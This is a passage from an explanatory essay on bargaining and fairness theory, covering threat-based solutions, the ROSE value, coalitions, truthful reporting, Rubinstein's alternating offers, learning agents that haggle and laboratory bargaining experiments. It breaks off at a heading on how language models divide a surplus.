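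The model is simplest when the players can pay each other and a unit of money is worth the same to both. Let *s* be the largest total they can reach, and let the threats leave them with *t*₁ and *t*₂. Splitting the gain equally gives player 1

*t*₁ + (*s* − *t*₁ − *t*₂)/2 = *s*/2 + (*t*₁ − *t*₂)/2.

The total *s* is fixed, so player 1 wants threats that make the difference *t*₁ − *t*₂ as large as possible, and player 2 wants to make it as small as possible. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game over that difference. If *d* is the value of the game, player 1 gets (*s* + *d*)/2 and player 2 gets (*s* − *d*)/2.

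Kohlberg and Neyman give this example:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Player 1 has an advantage, although the players seem evenly placed. Swapping their payoffs gives the same set of four outcomes, and each player can guarantee itself exactly 0. But player 1 finishes 1 ahead of player 2 in every top-row outcome and 1 behind in every bottom-row outcome. Player 1 therefore threatens the top row, and player 2 can't change the difference. With *s* = 3 and *d* = 1, the players get 2 and 1. If player 2 threatens the right column, a breakdown would leave them with −1 and −2. Agreeing would then gain them 6 in total, and splitting that gain equally again gives them 2 and 1.

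In *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai found that all the major solutions with variable threats, though reached in different ways, coincide when two players can transfer utility and know the whole game. They call this shared solution the coco value because they calculate it from a cooperative part and a competitive part.

The agreement between the theories depends on what they assume about commitment. Nash's players have to carry out their threats if talks fail, even if they would rather not. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) modelled the bargaining in more detail, including a version without this commitment, and got different results. They could recover the original results only by adding further assumptions, which they concluded had been implicit.

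### Rewarding the ability to harm

In the version of the example where A and B control separate resources, they get (6, 2) if they don't cooperate, and Nash's rule gives them (7.5, 3). If A builds a device that can disable B's resource and threatens to use it, the disagreement point becomes (6, 0) and Nash's rule selects (9, 2). B then gets only what it could have produced without A's interference, and A gets all the gains from cooperation. The threat would be worth making even if carrying it out would lower A's own payoff by nearly 3.

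Alex Appel (Diffractor on LessWrong) objects to the coco value in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022). Under the coco value, if you acquire an option that is worth nothing to you but that someone else would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it. This gives everyone a reason to invent worse ways of hurting others. Developing them takes resources even if no one uses them, and someone might use them if negotiations fail.

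The result is less objectionable as a prediction. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's method to many players and use it to estimate how tempting corruption is. If a large number of people can produce nothing without a regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25% of their total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%, but if approval from either is enough, they are together worth only 8.5%. A penalty of half the lost output for wrongly refusing approval reduces the value of a single regulator's position from 25% to about 6%. Someone designing a licensing system could use these figures without thinking that regulators deserve the money.

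Appel traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the coco value, which requires that a player never does worse by having more actions available. This axiom fails in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A sensible opponent will swerve if your car was built without a steering wheel, but if you get one, the opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time. Similarly, you might pay a lot to someone who would otherwise hurt you through no choice of their own, but this doesn't mean you should pay someone who could simply choose not to hurt you.

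One commenter defended the threats by arguing that an updateless agent judges its policy as a whole, and the best policy may include a harmful response to failed negotiations if this makes failure unlikely. But the victim can also choose a policy, and may do best by being known to ignore such threats, so updatelessness doesn't determine which of them should give way.

Appel first suggested limiting the fallback to a correlated equilibrium, in which players base their actions on a shared random signal and neither gains by deviating. If talks failed, both players would then want to carry out their part. But most games have many correlated equilibria, so the players would have to bargain over which one to use.

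### The ROSE value

Later in 2022, Appel proposed a replacement called the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It assumes that players can pay each other, and with two players it works in three steps.

1. Give one player the initiative. This player commits to a strategy, knowing that the other will respond by serving its own interests.
2. The player with the initiative offers to pay the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead. It keeps the rest, and picks the strategy that makes this remainder as large as possible. The other player then proposes the best joint plan overall, guarantees the first player that remainder, and keeps everything else.
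3. Repeat with the initiative reversed, and average the two results.

Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the largest remainders that players 1 and 2 can each secure when they have the initiative. Player 1's ROSE value is then (*s* + *e*₁ − *e*₂)/2, which is Nash's formula for transferable payoffs with *d* replaced by *e*₁ − *e*₂.

When player 1 has the initiative in Kohlberg and Neyman's game, it commits to the top row. Player 2 prefers 1 to −2, so it chooses left, which gives (2, 1). When player 2 has the initiative, it commits to the right column. Player 1 prefers 1 to −1, so it chooses the bottom row, which gives (1, 2). Both outcomes have the largest possible total, so neither player needs to pay the other. Their average is (1.5, 1.5), whereas Nash's threats gave (2, 1). Player 2 no longer has to worry about (−1, −2), because it would only hurt itself by choosing right in response to top.

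If player 1 now gets a button that destroys $1,000 of player 2's money, the button is worth $500 to player 1 under Nash's method. Under the ROSE method, if player 1 has the initiative and presses the button, the total falls by $1,000, but so does the amount player 2 would get by serving its own interests. Player 1 gets the difference between the two, which doesn't change, so the button is worth nothing.

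This result depends on the strong assumption that the player without the initiative serves its immediate interests and doesn't adopt a policy designed to influence the other player's commitment. Appel deliberately stopped at this level because if the second player can choose a policy for responding, the first can choose a policy for responding to policies. At higher levels, both are drawn towards policies of hurting the other as much as possible unless it gives in. Stopping at the first level is reasonable if both players agree to it, but neither player has to agree.

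The method also protects only against harm that doesn't depend on what the victim does. If Alice invents an action that ruins every response Bob could make except the one that suits her, she can profit from this conditional threat. Appel argues that her profit is proportional to what she would gain by carrying out the threat, not to how much it would hurt Bob. If carrying it out would make her $10 better off and him $100 worse off, he only has to pay her $10. The method therefore limits such threats better than the coco value does, but doesn't make them useless. Appel proved that the ROSE value is the only one with the desired properties when one player can do nothing but pay, but had no equally satisfying argument for the general case.

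Without money, Appel uses the slope of the frontier as an exchange rate. An outcome is a ROSE point if both agents fall short of their best possible payoffs by the same amount at that rate. For A and B, whose best payoffs are 12 and 6, there are two:

| ROSE point | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 6 | 2 | 3 units of A's for 1 of B's |
| (7.5, 3) | 4.5 | 3 | 3 units of A's for 2 of B's |

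Making disagreement worse for B moved the Nash outcome to (8.25, 2.5), but it doesn't move either of these points. B prefers the first point, however, and A prefers the second. Appel suggests that agents in this position bargain again over the remaining points, with each round covering a smaller difference than the last.

### Slepnev's two proposals

In 2009, Slepnev had tried to solve the problem of fairness for programs that can read each other's code. His first proposal, in July, used only the Pareto frontier. It gives each agent a weight inversely proportional to the range of its payoffs on the frontier, and the agents choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of payoffs. For A and B this gives (6, 4), the same result as Dhillon and Mertens's method, and like that method it doesn't depend on the units of either agent's scale.

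Wei Dai found a flaw that changing the weights could not fix. Suppose A discovers that it can take 7 and leave B with nothing. The outcome (7, 0) is below the frontier, so adding it changes neither the frontier nor the weights. The proposal still recommends (6, 4), but A would rather take the 7. The same problem affects any rule that depends only on the frontier, because we can always add a wasteful option that gives one agent more than the rule does. Slepnev accepted the argument as conclusive and abandoned the approach.

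His next proposal, later that year, took account of what players can secure alone. It used the Shapley value, a rule for any number of players who can transfer payoffs. Each player receives the amount it adds to what the group can secure when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time. If two players can secure 2 each alone and 6 together, each adds 2 when it joins first and 4 when it joins second, so each receives the average, 3.

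Slepnev noticed that the result could depend on tiny changes in payoffs that seem irrelevant. A game like the one he used shows how:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 2, 4 | 3, 2 |

The players can earn at most 6 together, by choosing bottom and left. Each can secure 2.5 alone by randomising, so the Shapley value gives them 3 each. If we raise player 1's payoff at the bottom right from 3 to 3.1, player 1 can secure slightly more, and its share rises to about 3.02. The players would never choose that outcome, and they could reach (3, 2) anyway by a lottery over the other three outcomes. Slepnev found this disturbing. But it doesn't seem to be much of a defect, since the shares change by even less than the payoff, and outcomes nobody wants can still affect what each player could get without the other.

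He then described a program that uses this division. If all the players submit it, the programs choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and divide that total according to the Shapley value. If some players submit anything else, the remaining programs cooperate to minimize those players' total payoff. Slepnev argued that no group could gain by deviating, because its members' Shapley values add up to at least what the group could secure on its own.

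In 2011 Slepnev added a note that a reader had found a mistake, which made the result much less applicable than he had thought. The proof goes wrong where it moves from single players to groups. It relies on the fact that two groups can always secure at least as much together as apart. This guarantees that each player's Shapley value is at least what that player can secure alone, but not that a pair's combined Shapley values are at least what the pair can secure together. For example, if three players divide a pie by majority vote, any two can take the whole pie. The Shapley value gives each player a third, so a pair that follows the program gets only two thirds.

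### When every coalition can walk away

With two parties, the only alternative to an agreement is no agreement. With three or more, any subset of them, called a coalition, can make a separate deal, so a division lasts only if no coalition could make all its members better off by acting alone. The set of divisions that meet this condition is called the core.

When ten selfish agents divide Hanson's pie by majority vote, some majority can always do better by voting for a different division. Any six agents can take the whole pie. However the agents divide it, groups of six hold 60% on average, so at least one group holds 60% or less. Its members can vote themselves the rest and all do better. Even if the division is equal, six agents with a tenth each can vote themselves a sixth each. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that game theorists say the core is empty in this situation.

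Another commenter showed that three agents are enough for an endless cycle of offers. A and B agree to take 50% each. C offers B 55% and keeps 45%. A then offers C an even split, B offers A 55%, and C can repeat its original offer to B. The commenter suggested that if someone were going to stop the bargaining at an arbitrary moment, the agents would do about as well on average by settling for a third each. That may persuade cautious agents to settle, but two of them could still do better by excluding the third just before the end.

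Hanson was more hopeful. He suggested that in a society of humans and AIs, the AIs could not conspire to change the constitution and exclude the humans, because other coalitions would overturn any new arrangement. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on this. The argument seems weak if the agents can sign binding contracts, which would end the cycle of coalitions replacing one another.

When the core isn't empty, coalitions can still affect the division. Suppose three players can share 12 if they all cooperate, each gets 0 alone, and players 1 and 2 can get some smaller amount as a pair. Vohra and Ray extend Nash's rule to such cases. They subtract individual disagreement payoffs, as Nash did, but treat the alternatives open to coalitions only as limits that the agreement has to respect. The Shapley value instead gives the pair credit for its alternative in every case:

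| What players 1 and 2 can get as a pair | Vohra and Ray's rule | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4, 4, 4 | 5.17, 5.17, 1.67 |
| 10 | 5, 5, 2 | 5.67, 5.67, 0.67 |

An equal division already gives the pair 8, so an alternative worth 7 makes no difference under Vohra and Ray's rule. Player 3 would prefer their rule, and the other two would prefer the Shapley value.

These figures assume that players 1 and 2 could split their 10 however they liked. Vohra and Ray then require a breakaway coalition to divide its gains by the same rule as everyone else. The pair would have to split its 10 equally, so giving either player 5 is enough to stop them from leaving together. The outcome becomes (5, 3.5, 3.5) or (3.5, 5, 3.5).

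This requirement also stops the cycle in Hanson's pie, which depended on unequal offers in which two agents kept a quarter each and gave four others an eighth each. If any breakaway group of six must share equally, each member gets a sixth, so the group can form only if all six currently have less than that. Giving five agents a sixth each therefore prevents any breakaway, because every group of six includes at least one of them. Vohra and Ray's rule then divides the remaining sixth equally among the other five, who get a thirtieth each. But all ten agents started in the same position, and the rule doesn't determine which five get five times as much as the others.

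### Misreporting preferences

So far we have assumed that the agents know each other's payoffs. In practice, they usually have to tell each other what they want, and the rule divides the gains according to what they say.

Suppose A and B choose among the three plans worth (0, 6), (6, 4) and (12, 0), or lotteries over them, with a disagreement point of (0, 0). A falsely claims that the middle plan is worth only 4.5 to it. Applied to the reported payoffs, Nash's rule selects a lottery with an 80% chance of the middle plan and a 20% chance of A's favourite. A's true expected payoff rises from 6 to 7.2, and B's falls from 4 to 3.2.

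B can respond with a lie of its own. If B claims that A's favourite plan would leave B 2 units worse off than no deal, the rule reduces the chance of that plan to one in thirty, and the true payoffs are (6.2, 3.87). But lies can also destroy some of the gains. If B had instead claimed that the middle plan was worth only 2.5, that plan would have looked worse for both agents than a coin toss between the other two. The rule would have selected the coin toss, whose true payoffs are (6, 3), so B would have lost 1 compared with the honest outcome and A would have gained nothing.

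We might hope to find a better procedure, under which honesty pays and no gains go to waste. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this is impossible in a very simple case. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want, and each knows privately what it is worth to them. The two values are independent and could fall anywhere in their ranges, and the ranges overlap, so that neither party can be sure that a trade would be worthwhile. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem states that no procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

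- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and every other bargaining method, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has the same outcome as an equilibrium in which the parties report their values truthfully.

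Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for an object are each equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100. If they trade whenever the buyer values it more, a buyer who reports £60 gets the object 60% of the time. A buyer who values it at £61 could also report £60, and would gain £1 more from each trade than a buyer who values it at £60. To keep the £61 buyer honest, the procedure must therefore leave them about 60p better off on average than the £60 buyer. If we add up these differences from £0 and average over all buyers, the buyer must expect to gain at least £16.67. The same argument applies to the seller. But the trades produce average gains of only £16.67, half of what the two need in total, so someone else would have to pay the rest.

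Real procedures avoid the shortfall by giving up some trades. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, calculate that a seller who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer should ask for a price halfway between their own value and £100. A seller who values the item at £40 therefore asks for £70, and a buyer who values it at £60 refuses, although both would have gained from any price between £40 and £60. On average, the two get only three quarters of the possible gains.

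The buyer and seller do better if they submit bids simultaneously and trade at the midpoint between the bids whenever the buyer's is higher. The buyer still bids less than the item is worth to them, and the seller still asks for more than it is worth to them. In the standard equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £25. This achieves about 84% of the possible gains, the most any procedure can achieve here without outside money.

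Cramton's *Two Papers on Sequential Bargaining* (1984) points out that under such procedures, both parties may know after truthful reports that they could gain by trading, yet have to walk away. If they can't commit to walking away, they will resume bargaining, and anyone who expects this has less reason to bid seriously. Parties can instead reveal their values through how long they are willing to wait. A buyer who badly wants the object accepts early, while one who is nearly indifferent holds out for a lower price. But delay also reduces the gains from trade, and Cramton proves that full efficiency is still impossible when the parties are unsure whether they should trade immediately.

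The theorem does not apply if the seller's value is always below £100 and the buyer's is always above it, because a fixed price of £100 then works for both and neither has to report anything. Loertscher and Marx also show that bargaining can be efficient when each party owns part of the object and they have equal bargaining power. Neither knows beforehand whether they will buy or sell, so overstating or understating the object's value may leave them worse off.

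Agents that can read each other's code might avoid the theorem, since it applies only to private information. A could no longer claim that the middle plan was worth 4.5 if B could check. But instead of lying, an agent that can rewrite itself can change its preferences before the inspection and then report them truthfully. Dai raised this possibility in response to Slepnev's first proposal, noting that an agent could gain bargaining power by making itself value its favourite outcome less. Slepnev replied that most equilibria are vulnerable to this kind of self-handicapping, which Schelling had studied in people.

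Dai then suggested a new rule to fix this. It works out how the agents would want to change their preferences under the original rule, then chooses the outcome the original rule would give for those changed preferences. The agents would then have no reason to make the changes themselves. But as Dai acknowledged, the new rule may lack the properties that made the original attractive. If only A could change its preferences, its best change to the value of the middle plan would bring the outcome close to (7.5, 3) under Nash's rule. The new rule would give A nearly 7.5 without any such change, and B would lose about as much as if A had made it.

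## Can the bargaining process or convention settle the shares?

Dai's repair for self-handicapping makes a division rule more complicated, and many economists would say that A and B don't need such a rule. Two people haggling over a carpet can agree on a price without either persuading the other that it is fair. If the bargaining procedure leads to only one outcome, or if everyone already expects the same one, the shares are settled without a principle of fairness.

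### Naming demands at the same time

Nash described a procedure that economists now call the Nash demand game. Each player writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs.

This procedure settles very little, because it has many equilibria on the frontier and others that waste the gains. If A demands 12 and B demands 6, both get 0, and neither can do better by changing its own demand alone. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that players may also randomise. Suppose two players divide 100 and each demands either 30 or 70. A demand for 30 always succeeds, while a demand for 70 succeeds only if the other player demands 30. The two demands have the same expected payoff when the other player demands 30 with probability 3/7. In that equilibrium, both players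 demand 70 and get nothing about a third of the time, and each player's expected payoff is only 30.

Nash found a way to choose among the equilibria on the frontier. He supposed the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so demands near the frontier sometimes fail, and then let this uncertainty shrink. At (9, 2), asking for 1% more adds 0.09 to A's demand or 0.02 to B's. Three units of A's payoff trade for two of B's on that part of the frontier, so A's extra 1% overshoots the frontier three times as far as B's. If the risk of failure is just high enough to stop A from asking for more, B can still gain by asking for more. Their incentives to ask for more balance at (6, 4), where an extra 1% overshoots equally far for both.

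Rasmusen's own model builds a similar trade-off into the talks. Each player chooses how tough to be, and its share of the pie equals its share of the total toughness. But the probability that the talks collapse is one twelfth of that total. In the only equilibrium, both players choose a toughness of 3, so the talks collapse half the time and otherwise end in an equal split. If the risk of collapse rises more than proportionally with total toughness, the risk in equilibrium can be as small as we like.

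Intuitively, whoever has the larger share loses more if bargaining collapses, and so has less reason to be tough. This explains well why very unequal demands are unstable. But the exactly equal split comes from a formula that treats the players alike, and Rasmusen notes that the split becomes unequal if one player has more bargaining strength.

### Taking turns

Ariel Rubinstein (1982) found a procedure with a single outcome that doesn't depend on uncertainty about the frontier. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 either accepts it or refuses and proposes another in the next round. They continue to alternate, with no last round.

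A delay of one round multiplies the value of a share by *d*₁ for player 1 and by *d*₂ for player 2. These discount factors lie between 0 and 1, and a more patient player has a higher one.

If threats did not have to be credible, player 1 could still get 0.9 by threatening to refuse anything less. Binmore and colleagues follow Schelling in doubting such threats. The opponent can ignore a player who calls an offer final, unless that player would want to walk away after a refusal. Binmore and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's from every point in the talks, including points they never reach.

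The division then follows in four steps.

1. Let *x* be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and *y* player 2's share when player 2 proposes.
2. By refusing, player 2 can get *y* a round later, which is worth *d*₂*y* now. Player 1 offers exactly that and keeps *x* = 1 − *d*₂*y*.
3. In the same way, player 2 keeps *y* = 1 − *d*₁*x* when it proposes.
4. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

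These steps assume that a player always expects the same share from proposing, whatever has happened before. A proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton removes this assumption. Let *m* be the least that player 1 can get by proposing in any equilibrium, and *M* the most that player 2 can get by proposing. Player 2 accepts anything above *d*₂*M*, so *m* is at least 1 − *d*₂*M*. Player 1 can refuse and propose in the next round, so *M* is at most 1 − *d*₁*m*. Together, these imply that *m* is no lower than the value in step 4. Swapping "least" and "most" in the argument shows that player 1's maximum is no higher than that value, so only one division is possible, and the players agree on it at once.

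If player 1's discount factor is 0.9 and player 2's is 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. If we swap the factors, player 1 gets 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36, and player 2 gets about 0.64. Patience matters more here than moving first, since the more patient player gets the larger share in both cases. The advantage of starting disappears as the rounds become shorter. If the factors of 0.9 and 0.8 apply to a day's delay and the players can exchange offers every minute, the more patient player gets about 0.68 whoever starts.

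### Why the Nash outcome appears again

Rubinstein's procedure can also be applied to A and B. Suppose each refusal carries a 10% risk that the talks end permanently with payoffs (0, 0). Both agents then value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. This interpretation of the discount factor suits their payoffs because we measured them by the gambles each agent would accept.

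Whoever proposes will offer the other agent 0.9 times what that agent would get as the proposer. If A starts, the outcome is (6.55, 3.63), and if B starts, it is (5.90, 4.03). Going from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's payoff by 0.9 and divides B's by 0.9, so the product of the payoffs is the same for both, about 23.8. Two frontier points with the same product lie on either side of the point with the largest product. As the risk in each round shrinks, the two proposals approach that point, which is the Nash outcome of (6, 4). With a risk of 1%, A's proposal is (6.06, 3.96), and B's is almost exactly (6, 4).

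If the agents aren't equally patient, short rounds lead to the weighted version of Nash's rule. A's bargaining power *p* is B's discount rate divided by the sum of both agents' rates, where a higher rate means less patience. The outcome is A's old proposal of (9, 2) if B's rate is three times A's, and (3, 5) if A's rate is five times B's.

This improves on the vague idea of bargaining ability by replacing it with something we can measure. It doesn't show that the patient party deserves more. A hungry person is impatient for a meal, so the model predicts that they will get less of it. Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be.

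### Who chose the procedure?

Alternating offers are one of many procedures. If A can make a single offer that B must accept or refuse, B accepts almost anything, and the outcome is close to (12, 0). If B makes the only offer, the outcome is close to (0, 6).

Smaller changes matter too. Binmore and colleagues report that if each player loses a fixed amount per round of delay, instead of a percentage, the player who starts gets the whole pie when its loss per round is even slightly smaller than the other's. When its loss is slightly larger, it gets only an amount equal to the other player's loss per round. If the losses are equal and small enough, many divisions are possible, and the players may reach some of them only after a delay.

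The uniqueness result can also fail if the players have to divide a dollar into whole cents. When their discount factors are equal and above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium again, because losing a cent is worse than waiting another round. Binmore and colleagues think the units are usually small enough for this not to matter. That assumption seems less safe for programs that can exchange thousands of offers a second.

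Procedures affect human bargainers as well. Fanning and Kloosterman (2017) had people divide chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. In one treatment the proposer made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in the other the proposer could keep making offers until the responder accepted. Responders earned significantly more with repeated offers. A responder who can wait for a better offer has less reason to accept a poor one.

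A and B therefore disagree about the procedure for the same reason they disagree about the division. Choosing who makes the only offer means choosing between something close to (12, 0) and something close to (0, 6). They could bargain over the procedure, but they would need a procedure for that too. Often a law, custom or marketplace has already supplied one, and Rubinstein's model is then very useful. When none has, the best reason for two agents to choose alternating offers with short rounds is that it treats them alike, and equal treatment is itself a principle of fairness.

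### Starting high and learning to concede

Perhaps agents could learn to deal with each other by playing the same game many times, without an agreed procedure. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, sketched such a process in 2023 in comments on Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* (Gabor, 2024) describes it more fully.

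An ordinary Bayesian learner can learn to predict another agent only if one of its hypotheses describes that agent correctly. This condition is hard to meet when the other agent is as complicated as the learner. Infra-Bayesian learners can use hypotheses that predict some things and leave others open. They value a hypothesis by the payoff they could guarantee if it were true, whatever happens where it makes no prediction.

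A haggling agent first acts on its most optimistic hypothesis, then moves to a less optimistic one when the evidence contradicts it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start by defecting, because each assumes the other will cooperate anyway. When they soon see that they were wrong, they try hypotheses in which they cooperate some of the time, and the payoff each aims for gradually falls. Once both can get the payoffs they are aiming for, they may find hypotheses that the evidence doesn't contradict and keep to them.

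For A and B, the demands would start at 12 and 6. If both fall at a steady pace and would reach zero at the same time, they first become compatible at (6.86, 3.43), which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. If B lowers its demand at half its earlier pace, they first become compatible at (5.14, 4.29), so an agent gets more by conceding more slowly.

How quickly an agent concedes depends largely on its prior, the probabilities it initially gives its hypotheses. If it takes many ambitious hypotheses seriously, it needs longer to rule them out. But conceding slowly is risky, because the other agent may meanwhile give up on cooperation and fall back on the hypothesis that anything could happen, which no evidence can contradict. It then plays safe and stops looking for anything better. Gabor expects that two agents that concede at very different speeds would probably end up defecting against each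 other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

If agents could choose in advance how quickly to concede, they would face a game much like Chicken, as Kosoy points out. Conceding slowly corresponds to driving straight on and conceding quickly to swerving, and no pace is best against every opponent.

With three players, even agents that concede at the same pace can waste some of the gains. In one of Gabor's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie can each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If they ask for 3, 3 and 1, or for 1, 1 and 3, they all get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. All three start by asking for 3 and get nothing. When they come down to 2, Alice and Bob get what they ask for and stop conceding, so the outcome is (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for everyone.

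The argument for haggling is still informal. Kosoy at first said that such agents always reach an efficient outcome, but withdrew the claim while explaining the details. In a later review of Gabor's post, Kosoy wrote that there was not yet even a rigorous conjecture. If the idea works, it would explain how learners can reach the frontier without agreeing on a rule. Their shares would still depend on priors that neither agent chose for the other. An agent with an unlucky prior would have no particular reason to think the result was fair.

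### Focal points and conventions

Gabor also suggests that agents who consider simple hypotheses more probable will tend to settle on simple outcomes. This connects haggling to Schelling points, also called focal points, which Treutlein suggested for agents who never meet. For example, if three people win a prize for writing the letters A, B and C in the same order, most will write ABC because it stands out, even though no order is better than another.

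An equal split of a dollar stands out in the same way, and in the demand game it works because the players expect it, whether or not it is fair. If I expect you to demand fifty cents, I should demand fifty cents as well. If everyone expected the older player to get seventy cents, a split of seventy and thirty would work equally well.

It is less clear what stands out on A and B's frontier. The plan worth (6, 4) is the only agreement that gives both something without a lottery. A coin toss between their favourite plans is just as simple, but it wastes some of the gains. If somebody has written the payoffs as numbers, (4.5, 4.5) may stand out, but only because of the scale that person chose for each payoff.

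A shared history can make one outcome stand out. Peyton Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) models this with two populations whose members meet in pairs and play the demand game. Each player looks at a few recent demands from the other population and makes the demand that would have done best against them, but occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are rare, the populations spend most of their time at or near the Nash outcome if both sides look at the same number of past demands.

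The reason is again the percentage each side would lose. Suppose that agents like A and agents like B have settled on (9, 2). If some B's demand 2.1 by mistake, an A can avoid clashing with them by giving up 0.15, which is less than 2% of its payoff and worth doing if more than about 2% of B's make the higher demand. For the custom to move the same amount the other way, B's would have to give up 5% of their payoff, which takes about three times as many mistakes by A's. The custom is therefore more likely to drift towards B until it reaches (6, 4), where a small shift in either direction would require the same percentage loss from the side giving way.

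Populations can also get stuck with wasteful habits. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a single population in which successful demands become more common. If nearly everyone demands half, anyone who demands more or less does worse, so the habit lasts. But suppose half the population demands two thirds and the other half demands one third. Both groups then average one third, because those who demand two thirds get nothing when they meet each other. A newcomer who demands half averages only a quarter, so equal division can't take hold unless people who demand half meet one another more often than they would by chance.

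These models explain how a division can persist without anyone arguing for it. They don't help two agents who have no common history or whose societies have different customs.

### Telling people the prizes

Alvin Roth and his colleagues tested in the laboratory whether expectations like these affect bargaining. They needed to know how much each participant valued each outcome, so Roth and Michael Malouf designed a game in 1979 in which two people divide 100 lottery tickets. Someone with 40 tickets has a 40% chance of winning a prize and otherwise wins nothing. If the two don't agree in time, neither wins anything. If we set the utility of a player's prize to 1 and the utility of nothing to 0, 40 tickets are worth 0.4 to that player, whatever the prize is.

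A larger prize therefore only changes the scale of a player's utility. Nash's rule predicts 50 tickets each, even if one prize is three times the other. It makes the same prediction whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, report what happened. The players sat at separate computer terminals and typed messages to opponents they couldn't identify. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, and eight pairs knew only their own. In two of the four games, player 2 could have at most 60 tickets. The table gives player 1's average lead in tickets:

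| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Player 2's limit | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60 tickets | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60 tickets | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prizes divided the tickets almost equally. When players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got far more tickets, roughly 67 to 33 in the third game. These agreements fell between an equal split of the tickets and the 75 to 25 split that would have given both players the same expected winnings.

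The 60-ticket limit hardly mattered when the prizes were equal. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, player 1 should have received 25 more tickets than player 2 because player 1 could have gained more. In an earlier experiment by Nydegger and Owen (1975), ten pairs also divided a dollar equally, even though one person in each pair could receive at most 60 cents. These results favour contraction independence over individual monotonicity, at least as a description of how people bargain over one good.

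But Nydegger and Owen's experiment also goes against Nash's rule. They asked ten more pairs, who sat face to face, to divide 60 poker chips worth one cent each to one person and two cents each to the other. Nash's rule gives each person 30 chips. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the person who got one cent per chip and 20 to the other, so each person got 40 cents.

In 1981 Roth, Malouf and J. Keith Murnighan tested whether knowing the prizes mattered only because it gave players more arguments to use. They stated the prizes in chips, and in one condition players knew how many chips the other's prize contained but not what those chips were worth in money. These players could have argued for equal chips, as others had argued for equal money, but they divided the tickets about equally. Apparently the argument for equal money influenced players in a way that the argument for equal chips did not,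 presumably because people come to the laboratory with expectations about money.

### Who knows, and what they expect

In these experiments, either both players knew the other's prize or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separated the effects of what each player knew. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. They compared four cases: neither player knew both prizes, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or both did. For half the pairs, who knew both prizes was common knowledge, meaning that each player knew what the other knew, knew that the other knew this, and so on.

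According to the summary in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982), the agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. They clustered around 50 tickets each and the 20 to 80 split that gives both players equal expected winnings. Disagreements were more frequent when the players' information wasn't common knowledge.

This pattern makes sense if players appeal to whichever equality helps them. The player with the small prize gains from equal money but can't ask for it without knowing that the other prize is larger. The player with the large prize has no reason to bring it up. So each cluster rests on a recognisable idea of fairness, and what the players know affects which idea they can use.

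Roth and Schoumaker then tried to change the expectations directly. Thirty students played the ticket game 25 times, with prizes of $40 and $10. Twenty of them, in two groups of ten, unknowingly played their first 15 games against a computer. For one group, the computer bargained for a 20 to 80 split in favour of the $10 player. When it played against a $40 player, it demanded between 75 and 80 tickets and never gave way. For the other group, it bargained for an equal split. The remaining ten students played only against each other.

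In the last ten games, all the students played against members of their own group and could see how their opponents had recently behaved. When they agreed, the $40 players got these average shares:

| Earlier experience | $40 player's share of the tickets |
|---|---|
| Computer promoted 20 to 80 | 27.3% |
| No computer | 43.2% |
| Computer promoted 50 to 50 | 49.7% |

The differences didn't fade over the ten games. The students in all three groups had the same options, prizes and rules, so a theory that uses only those can't explain why the groups reached different agreements. Students who expected their opponent to be tough made concessions, which confirmed the opponent's expectation of a good deal.

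The experiment is good evidence that shared expectations can settle a division. It also shows that quite different expectations can be equally self-sustaining, and the experimenters chose which expectations each group would have. Thirty years later, Crawford (2013) wrote in *Behavioural Economics* that the questions bargaining experiments raise about the theory were still unresolved.

### How language models divide a surplus

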